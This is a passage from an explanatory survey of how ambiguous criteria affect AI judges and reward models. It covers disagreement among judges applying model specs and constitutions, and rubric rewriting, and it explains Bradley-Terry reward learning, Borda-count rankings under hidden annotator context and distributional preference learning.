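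The 31% is the largest loss Guerdan and colleagues found, and it depends on an assumption about how people would respond. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that someone who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. In the "genius" example that probability is 45 out of 85, or 53%. They based the range of probabilities on the AI judges' behaviour, and people might fall outside it.

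The measure of success also used response sets, which gave the response-set method an advantage. This measure suits a moderator who wants to catch anything that could reasonably be called toxic. A developer who wants to predict which option people will pick when they must choose one should still validate the judge on forced choices.

Teams can still use forced-choice data they have already collected. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking for both kinds of rating on a small sample, estimating F from it, and applying the estimate to the rest. In a preliminary version of the study, an estimate from 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. That result also relied on simulated people, and an estimate from one group of raters may not fit another.

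### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Developers can also try to remove the ambiguity by stating which reading they want. Whether they should depends on the kind of labels they want. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive labels, which record annotators' own views, from prescriptive labels, which apply a stated rule.

Disagreement between annotators means something different under each approach. If the instruction is "Would you find this comment toxic?", a 60–40 split may accurately describe opinion. The team should keep the split, and a longer definition of "toxic" would distort the result. If the instruction is "Does this comment break our rule against personal insults?", the same split means that some annotators have misapplied the rule or that the rule doesn't cover the case, and the team should find out which.

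Checking an AI judge against human labels can mislead when the people and the judge were given different kinds of instruction. Suppose a company's policy allows insults in quotations, and the judge's prompt includes that policy. If the human labels come from a dataset in which people gave their own opinions, the judge will be marked wrong on quoted insults for following the policy correctly, and changing it to agree more with the labels would make it worse at applying the policy.

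### One written rulebook, three judges

Judges given the same detailed document may still interpret it differently. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full Model Spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

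Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses, and their overall kappa was 0.42. Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If "agreement" means making the same decision about whether to flag a response, Claude flagged and o3 accepted about 22% of all responses, while o3 flagged and Claude accepted about 10%.

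One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response gave a detailed outline that omitted both. The judge o3 accepted it because nothing in the outline was false, but Claude rejected it because omitting two well-established theories conflicted with the requirement of factual accuracy. The Model Spec requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether a deliberate omission violates that requirement. In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the response refused. Gemini accepted the refusal under a principle that lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests, but Claude rejected it under a principle that lets users have their own material transformed.

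Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from differences in interpretation, not oversights. They give no count, and they designed the test requests to bring principles into conflict, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't estimate agreement on everyday requests. They also used 2025 models as judges.

The disagreement still affects any single compliance figure. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's five models differed most. All five responses had a problem in 9.7% of these requests if a majority of judges had to object to a response, and in 49.4% if one objection was enough. Either number would be hard to interpret without the voting rule.

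### Rewriting rules until judges agree

Courts have long had to apply broadly worded laws to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took two ways the legal system deals with this problem and adapted them for AI judges. The first is to tell judges how to interpret a rule, as legal conventions do for courts. The second is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or agency might.

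They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and turned each into a requirement on a single response. Five open-weight models then judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied. He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of judges who gave verdict k. For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

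On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Judges can read this rule as requiring an explicit sign of goodwill or as only forbidding signs of ill will. A reply that explains how to sort a spreadsheet expresses no desire, so it fails on the first reading and passes on the second.

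He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive instructions based on legal practice, such as to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. Without an instruction, the models generally leaned towards broad readings, though this varied by rule. For the five rules with the most disagreement, the team then repeated the test on 5,000 conversations with each of the 12 instructions, giving all five judges the same one each time. Disagreement was usually lower than with no instruction, but only a few of the instructions reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

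Judges can agree with each other under either the narrow or the broad instruction, yet reach opposite verdicts under the two. Someone still has to choose which reading to use, although the instruction makes that choice explicit and the same for every judge.

To test rewriting, the team used one judge model with each of the 12 instructions in turn, as a stand-in for 12 interpreters. Another model proposed new wordings, and the process favoured those that lowered the entropy. These are the selected revisions, in shortened form, with their average entropy on the 5,000 conversations:

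| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Contain nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
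| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. But the top three revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban. For example, an old rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one forbids promoting it. A pasta recipe doesn't literally discourage torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it follows the old rule, but they all agree that it follows the new one. Much of the improvement may come from ordinary replies like this. The two rules also differ when a user praises a torturer and the model politely changes the subject, which satisfies the new rule but arguably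 breaks the old one.

Entropy can't detect such a change, because a rule that every response passes would have zero entropy. He and colleagues reduced this risk in one of their two rewriting methods by penalising large edits. They also state that consistency does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

The concern about intent can be tested when human ratings exist. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply rubrics from three public datasets. They split each rubric into clauses, identified the clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had another model, which saw no human ratings, clarify them. As a control, the same model edited an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

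On SummEval, where experts had rated news summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance, the results were:

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses edited | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Clarifying the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another, while the control edits did not. This suggests that the judges' disagreements pointed to places where they read the rubric differently. But the clearer rubric did not detectably improve the judges' agreement with the experts. The difference was −0.007 (95% interval: −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss is still possible.

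Han and Kim attribute this to the editing model having no information about which reading the experts had used. It could make a vague clause precise, but it might choose the wrong meaning, and then all five judges would follow it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found the same problem in their personal-information benchmark, where a default setting favoured one annotator's version of the key. In Han and Kim's study, the default is the editing model's interpretation.

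The other two datasets showed no clear effect on either kind of agreement. In one of them, HealthBench, physicians had judged whether medical answers met certain criteria. The team edited only five of the 34 criteria, covering 15% of the items, so any effect would have been hard to see. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editing model, and Claude models may interpret edited text similarly.

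Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which clauses need attention, because two judges can make the same mistake. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a reply made up entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply should fail, then recorded that it met the criterion. Han and Kim treat this as an ambiguity in how a negative criterion maps onto a verdict. But the criterion is explicit about which verdict to record, so this seems better described as a mistake.

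### When the rubric omits the weights

A rubric can define every criterion precisely and still not determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one option in at most 12 words. Each reply meets two of the rubric's four criteria. If the criteria about options and cost are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric gives no weights, so a judge that picks a winner has added a preference of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" if the judge doesn't state what it added.

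To test whether judges can leave a comparison undecided when each reply is better on some criteria, researchers told six open-weight models which reply was better on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one reply was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, declare a tie if the replies matched on all five, and otherwise answer "underdetermined". The researchers also explicitly told them not to count which reply won more criteria.

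With reasoning switched off, all six models correctly judged all 2,566 comparisons with a clear winner and all 289 ties. But on the 1,345 comparisons where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Many of those choices changed when the replies swapped places. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same reply in both orders, that reply had won more criteria, so the banned rule would have given the same result.

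Models that reasoned before answering made only two violations in 9,720 judgments. They did less well when they had to read actual replies and the rubric didn't say how to handle conflicts. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, GPT-6.1-sol added a preference without stating it. Better reasoning can make a judge follow a rule, but it can't determine how much weight each criterion should get if nobody has decided that.

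Writing down the weights would settle these conflicts in principle, but people would still disagree on the scores being weighted. Pan and colleagues used ratings from MultiPref to predict each person's overall preference, limiting the test to comparisons where the criterion scores produced a clear winner. The prediction was wrong for 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores for each criterion, and for 28.8% when it used the average of other raters' scores. People evidently differ a great deal over how helpful or truthful a reply is, even before they weigh one quality against another. Some of the gap, though, may arise because raters who have already decided which reply is better adjust the individual scores to match.

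### What detailed rules settle and what they leave open

There is still a strong case for exams and moderation services to write down which reading of the criteria applies. Two candidates who omit the same citation should get the same mark, and they can prepare better if they know how many marks they will lose for the omission. A published rule is also much easier to challenge than a standard that exists only in one examiner's habits or a model's training. If the Thai regulations stated which band applies, anyone who thought it too harsh could argue for changing it.

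When a rule settles which reading of the criteria counts, that reading becomes official because of who wrote the rule, even if many competent readers would have preferred another. This matters most when people dispute what the words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, and an AI judge has to apply one meaning of each. Defining the terms would make its verdicts more consistent, but whoever wrote the definitions would be taking a side in a political argument. Keeping the terms broad leaves the choice of meaning to the judge, where it is harder to see.

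As He and colleagues point out, lawmakers sometimes leave wording broad on purpose because it helps them reach agreement and lets the law adapt to new circumstances. Courts can then correct a bad interpretation and explain why. Developers who leave a principle broad usually have no comparable process for reviewing how an AI judge applied it.

More detailed criteria also create new borderline cases. Suppose a developer defines a toxic comment as "an insult aimed at someone in the conversation". A rude remark about an absent politician is then clearly not toxic. But raters still have to decide whether "Nice work, genius" is an insult, and whether a person who left an hour ago is still in the conversation. The developer could add each answer to the guidelines, but longer guidelines are harder to remember and apply.

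Rule-writers can look for some of these cases in advance. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a policy's ambiguity as disagreement over whether concrete actions comply with it. Its method includes asking a language model for short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. Before any judge applies a rule, a developer could ask the people responsible for it to decide such scenarios, and record their decisions as worked examples. Those decisions would provide evidence of what the rule-writers meant, which Han and Kim's editing model lacked.

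## What a reward model learns when annotators read a prompt differently

A reward model learns what makes a good reply from annotators' choices between pairs of replies, whereas an AI judge works from written criteria that people can inspect and clarify.

Suppose the developer collects three replies to the earlier request to rewrite the telescope sentence for a child:

- R1: "I looked through a telescope and saw the man."
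- R2: "I saw a man who was carrying a telescope."
- C: both versions, with a note that the sentence could mean either.

Sixty percent of annotators think the speaker used the telescope, so they rank R1 first, C second and R2 last. The other 40% think the man had it, so they rank R2 first, C second and R1 last. C covers both readings, but each annotator prefers the response that covers only their own.

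### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The Rasch model for test questions uses the same curve, with the question's difficulty in place of the other reply's score.

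Each training record contains a prompt x, the reply y⁺ that an annotator chose and the reply y⁻ that they rejected. Training looks for scores that minimise this loss:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the model gives a reply an 88% chance of winning, the record adds 0.13 to the loss when the annotator chooses that reply and 2.13 when the annotator chooses the other.

The formula contains only the prompt and the two replies, so it omits how the annotator read the prompt. R1 wins about 60 of 100 comparisons with R2, and the model treats the split as random variation around a single difference in quality. It would fit the same scores if everyone had read the prompt the same way and found R1 slightly better.

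The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result of doing this perfectly:

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β r(y))

The developer chooses β, which controls how strongly the scores change the chatbot. With a large β, a small difference in score can shift most of the probability to one reply.

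Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly with a loss of the same form. DPO doesn't recover how annotators read the prompt either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO ranks replies in the same order as a reward model would.

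### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that order. It defines hidden context as anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as income, a lapse of judgment or an unrecorded reading of the prompt.

They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies:

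BC(a) = average over all replies b of p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, across all hidden contexts. The theorem is that a has a higher fitted score than b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any reply any score. It also requires the loss to have a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

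The proof works because training balances wins. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to any one score can't reduce it. The slope of the loss with respect to a reply's score is the number of wins the model predicts for that reply minus the number it actually had. The slope must be zero, so without the penalty on large scores:

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

If we count a comparison of each reply with itself as half a win, all replies face the same opponents. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every reply, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score. The argument doesn't require the annotators to agree or the model to predict any particular comparison correctly. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance of wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though earlier writers had assumed that a single set of scores generated the data.

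### Why the reply that serves everyone loses

The theorem determines how a reward model ranks the three telescope replies. The table gives each reply's share of wins and its fitted score:

| Reply | Against R1 | Against C | Against R2 | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 | −0.27 |

The totals are Borda counts before averaging, and averaging doesn't change the order. We can find the scores by setting C's score to 0. R1 then has some score t and, by symmetry, R2 has −t. R1's predicted wins must add up to 1.2, so σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.2, which gives t ≈ 0.27. With these scores, the model predicts that R1 beats C 56.7% of the time and beats R2 63.3% of the time. The true figure is 60% in each case, so both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the right total.

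Now suppose a reply's utility, meaning how useful it is to a given person, is 1 if that person ranks it first, 0.8 if they rank it second and 0 if they rank it last. The average utility is 0.6 for R1, 0.8 for C and 0.4 for R2. C is the best reply on average, but the reward model scores R1 higher.

Further training magnifies the mistake. If the chatbot originally gave each reply with equal probability and β is 10, it will give R1 93% of the time and C 6% of the time. Its average utility rises only from 0.60 to 0.61, while a chatbot that always gave C would reach 0.80.

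Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judging replies by average utility can let a few people with extreme preferences dominate. The average is easier to defend when annotators disagree about what a sentence means. Each user who sends the telescope request has one meaning in mind, which the chatbot doesn't know. If users intend each meaning as often as the annotators chose it, the average utility is the reply's expected usefulness to such a user.

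### What the comparisons can't reveal

A better training algorithm could not reliably fix this using the same data. Suppose C is long and confusing, so that second place is worth 0.3 instead of 0.8. Everyone still ranks the replies in the same order, so the comparisons don't change, but R1 is now the best reply on average. C is better than R1 only if second place is worth more than 0.6, and pairwise comparisons don't record how much better one reply is than another.

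Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot always learn from comparisons which of two alternatives is better on average. Their example has two alternatives, a and b, and two equally common hidden contexts. Alternative a is always worth 0. In one version, b is worth 3 or −1 depending on the context, so it is better on average. In the other, b is worth 1 or −3, so it is worse on average. Half of the comparisons favour b in both versions, so an algorithm that sees only the comparisons must give the same answer to both and be wrong about one.

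That proof assumes people always choose the reply they find more useful. If they choose less consistently when two replies are close in usefulness, the comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this helps. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model with sharpness k. At k = 5, someone comparing a perfect reply with a useless one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time.

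If each person supplies only one comparison, then for any training method there is a population for which the best possible average utility is at least this many times what the method achieves:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

At k = 5 this limit is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. For large k, the worst case for a standard reward model is at least about twice this limit. The loss in the telescope example is smaller than these worst cases, at 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3.

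Asking the same person about the same pair several times can help. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), the number of repeats needed to rank systems by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two systems' averages, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. Public datasets rarely contain even a few such repeats. The paper cites an early dataset from the chatbot leaderboard LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

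Repeating a comparison measures strength of preference only if people sometimes change their answers, and do so less often when they care more. Someone who is sure that the man had the telescope will choose R2 over C every time, whether C is nearly as good or almost useless. For such people, 100 repeats would give no more information about utility than one.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how long annotators take to choose, which could separate strong from weak preferences even if the choices never change. But an annotator who notices a second meaning in the prompt may also take longer, however strongly they prefer one reply. The method also assumes all annotators need the same amount of evidence before they decide.

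### How other replies change the winner

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises over divisive options. In the telescope example it does the opposite, because R1 and R2 are C's only competitors. Suppose the developer adds two clumsier replies: S1, a badly worded version of R1, and S2, a badly worded version of R2. Annotators prefer C to the clumsy version of their own reading, and consider both replies with the wrong meaning equally useless. The Borda totals are then:

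| Reply | Wins against the other four |
|---|---|
| C | 3.0 |
| R1 | 2.6 |
| R2 | 1.9 |
| S1 | 1.4 |
| S2 | 1.1 |

C now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind about R1, R2 or C. C beats both clumsy replies every time. R1 beats S1 in only 80% of comparisons, because people who think the man had the telescope choose between the two at random. It beats S2 in only 60%. Which reply the reward model scores highest therefore depends partly on which other replies the developer included.

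Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change on 136. The study used survey answers rather than chatbot replies, and the preference strengths were estimates, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to invented examples. Even unlimited data would not remove it.

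Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head votes they win. A majority prefers R1 to each of the other four replies, so R1 returns to first place, ahead of C. The vote also removes the 60–40 split from the reward model's training data, where R1 now beats C every time.

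### When a single score is good enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the reward model ranks replies correctly by average utility if hidden context adds random noise to each reply's utility, and that noise is independent across replies and follows the same distribution for all of them (with a mild condition on its shape). Ordinary lapses of attention might produce noise close to this kind.

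When a prompt is ambiguous, the utilities of different responses can change together. Taking "with the telescope" to describe the seeing raises the utility of R1 and lowers that of R2, while C has a utility of 0.8 on either reading.

Shirali and colleagues describe a looser condition, in which a single score works as an approximation if people's utility differences vary little or the curve σ is close to a straight line over the range of those differences. If everyone prefers one reply to another by between 0.4 and 0.6, treating them all as 0.5 introduces little error. If half prefer the first reply by 4 and half prefer the second by 3, the average difference is still 0.5 in favour of the first. A single-score model would then predict that the first reply wins 62% of the time, but it would actually win about 51%.

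A developer can test whether one set of scores could have produced the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a single set could have done so exactly when the odds for every pair are a ratio of two numbers, one for each reply. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the telescope example, R1 beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, and C beats R2 at the same odds. R1 should then beat R2 at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. It wins only 60% of the time, so no single set of scores can match all three results.

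This test requires several replies to the same prompt and many comparisons of each pair. MultiPref, the preference dataset that Jha analysed, has about two pairs per prompt and four annotators per pair, which is far too few. Passing it wouldn't rule out hidden readings, either. A single pair always passes, and Pukdee and colleagues' result concerns how well the model predicts choices, not whether it ranks replies by average utility.

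Real reward models also violate the theorem's assumption that each reply can receive any score. One network scores every reply to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind, which adds up weighted features of the text, can rank a reply below one that every annotator liked less. The Borda result therefore describes what training would produce under ideal conditions.

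### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They call the approach distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's range exceeds one from B's:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

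Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads each reply's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Training in both versions favours score ranges that make the annotators' choices likely. A wide range indicates that the reply's value depends on information the model isn't given, and the range would stay wide even with unlimited data.

A developer can use the range cautiously by ranking each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, such as the one it exceeds 99% of the time. R1 is useless to 40% of users, so its cautious score should be 0. C's should be 0.8, so C would rank first.

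The team tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. When a developer combines the two parts, the standard behind each choice becomes hidden context. Something similar could happen without combining data if some annotators took an instruction to choose the "better" reply to mean the more helpful one and others took it to mean the less harmful one.

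At first, the prompts revealed the supposedly hidden context, which was whether annotators had judged responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. The harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the helpfulness prompts were mostly ordinary requests. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them on 63% of comparisons.

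They then gave the trained models 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful reply, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts:

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
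|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, the ten-score model chose the harmful reply in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but it was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring. When the team ranked replies by average score instead, both new models chose the harmful reply more often than the standard model did.

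The ranges also showed that the combined data mixed two standards. The team calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between replies and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation model, the share from replies was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the ten-score model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the first model scored 0.53 on the combined data and the second scored 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, the share is useful only for comparing datasets under the same model.

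It's less clear that the method would find the right ranges for the telescope replies. It treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, but the reading that makes R1 useful makes R2 useless. Two very different sets of ranges reproduce all three 60–40 splits to within a fifth of a percentage point:

| | R1 (mean, deviation) | C | R2 | Best cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A | 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.01 | −0.0036, 0.01 | C |
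| Fit B | 0.0036, 0.01 | 0, 0.01 | −0.25, 1 | R1 |

Under fit A, only R1 appears to depend on hidden context, and cautious scoring picks C. Under fit B, only R2 does, and cautious scoring picks R1. Data from other prompts might favor one fit, but these comparisons can't distinguish between them.

### Three explanations for an even split

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know why annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what different kinds of feedback can reveal about this, without assuming that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model or any other score-based model. If annotators split 50–50 between two replies, for example, anonymous forced choices look the same whether each person is choosing at random, the annotators form two settled camps, or nobody has a preference and the format is forcing them to pick.

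They describe each comparison with three quantities. Count a choice of one reply as +1, a choice of the other as −1 and no preference as 0. Then μ is the average response, α is the share of responses with no preference, and τ is persistent disagreement, meaning how much people's own long-run averages vary from person to person. Forced choices reveal μ exactly. The theorem says that they limit the other two only as follows:

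α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every non-negative combination within these limits fits the data equally well. When 60% of annotators choose R1 over C, μ is 0.2. Persistent disagreement could then be anything from 0 to 0.96, and the share with no preference anything from 0 to 0.8. Adding annotators would make the estimate of μ more precise but would not narrow either range.

Two changes to data collection supply the missing information. Asking the same person again reveals τ, and letting people abstain reveals α. For an even split, the three explanations predict:

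| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer needs both repeat labels and an abstain option to tell all three cases apart. Repeat labels separate the settled camps from the other two cases, and the abstain option identifies the people with no preference.

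Persistent disagreement has a simple link to how often labels differ:

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ / 2

This follows from the product of two labels, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The chance of a mismatch is therefore (1 − average product) / 2. For labels from two different people, the average product is μ². For two labels from the same person, it is μ² + τ, because a lasting preference makes their answers match more often. A mismatch is therefore more likely between two people than within one person, by τ / 2.

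When comparing R1 with C, two annotators disagree 48% of the time. Suppose annotators change their own answers 25% of the time, about the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues found across four language tasks. Then τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.25) = 0.46, or about half its maximum.

The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preferences are accounted for. τ will look too large if people remember their earlier choice and repeat it, and smaller if they read the telescope sentence differently the second time, even if both readings are valid. The theory also assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either reply. Some may always pick the longer one, which would look like a lasting preference.

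People may not use an abstain option, just as inference annotators seldom selected a second label. Saravanan and colleagues also put ties, refusals and replies that people can't compare into a single category, though a developer might want to treat them differently.

All the tests used synthetic data built from the proofs. The tests simulated comparisons that called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising replies, or asking for more information. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than guessing with 512 choices per comparison. Adding either repeats or an abstain option resolved part of the confusion, but only adding both reliably identified all three cases. These results confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show that real annotators satisfy those assumptions.

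The amount of data needed could also be a problem. The simulations used at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with an abstain option per comparison. To guarantee 95% success on a single comparison with the same settings, the paper's formula requires about 9,000 repeat pairs, 36,000 ordinary labels and 570 labels with an abstain option. The formula is conservative, but even 64 repeats would be a lot for one pair of replies, so a developer would probably have to estimate τ for groups of similar prompts.

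A large τ could have causes other than annotators reading the prompt differently. Saravanan and colleagues list task interpretation as one possible cause of persistent disagreement, along with lasting values, grading standards and tastes in style. To test whether the ambiguity is responsible, a developer could change the sentence to "I used a telescope to see the man" and collect repeat labels again. If τ falls close to zero, the ambiguity probably caused the disagreement. If it stays high, the annotators probably disagree about something else, such as whether a child needs the extra explanation in C.

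## What annotators disagree about in preference data, and how training can keep it

Annotators may disagree about the telescope replies because they read the sentence differently, but in other cases they may disagree because some want a shorter answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of such disagreements in two real preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people score each reply from 1 to 5, and a person's preferred reply is the one they scored higher.

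Zhang and colleagues called a comparison divergent if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons were divergent. The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and assigned likely causes, often more than one per comparison:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
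|---|---|---|
| Length of the replies | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The remaining categories concern refusals, which were much more common in MultiPref.

One of the underspecified prompts asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. The two replies are both reasonable. In one, the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other, it prints a database's command prompt and waits for input.

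Multiplying the shares suggests that different readings of the prompt affect about 8% of MultiPref comparisons and 5% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The real figures could be higher, because the category covers only pairs whose replies follow different readings. If both replies assume that the speaker used the telescope, an annotator who thinks the man had it may find both useless and choose between them on style.

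Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their method can't fully support this, because they looked for reasons why two sensible people might disagree. If a careless annotator chose at random between a long reply and a short one, they would probably attribute the resulting disagreement to "length". Their "errors" category doesn't capture such carelessness, since it covers faults in the replies that annotators noticed or weighed differently. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found that experts' guesses about annotators' reasons in language inference often didn't match the reasons annotators gave.

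### Confident scores for divided opinions

If people disagree strongly about two replies, a reward model should arguably give the replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several models, including one trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores. That model's scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better. The average gap was still 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

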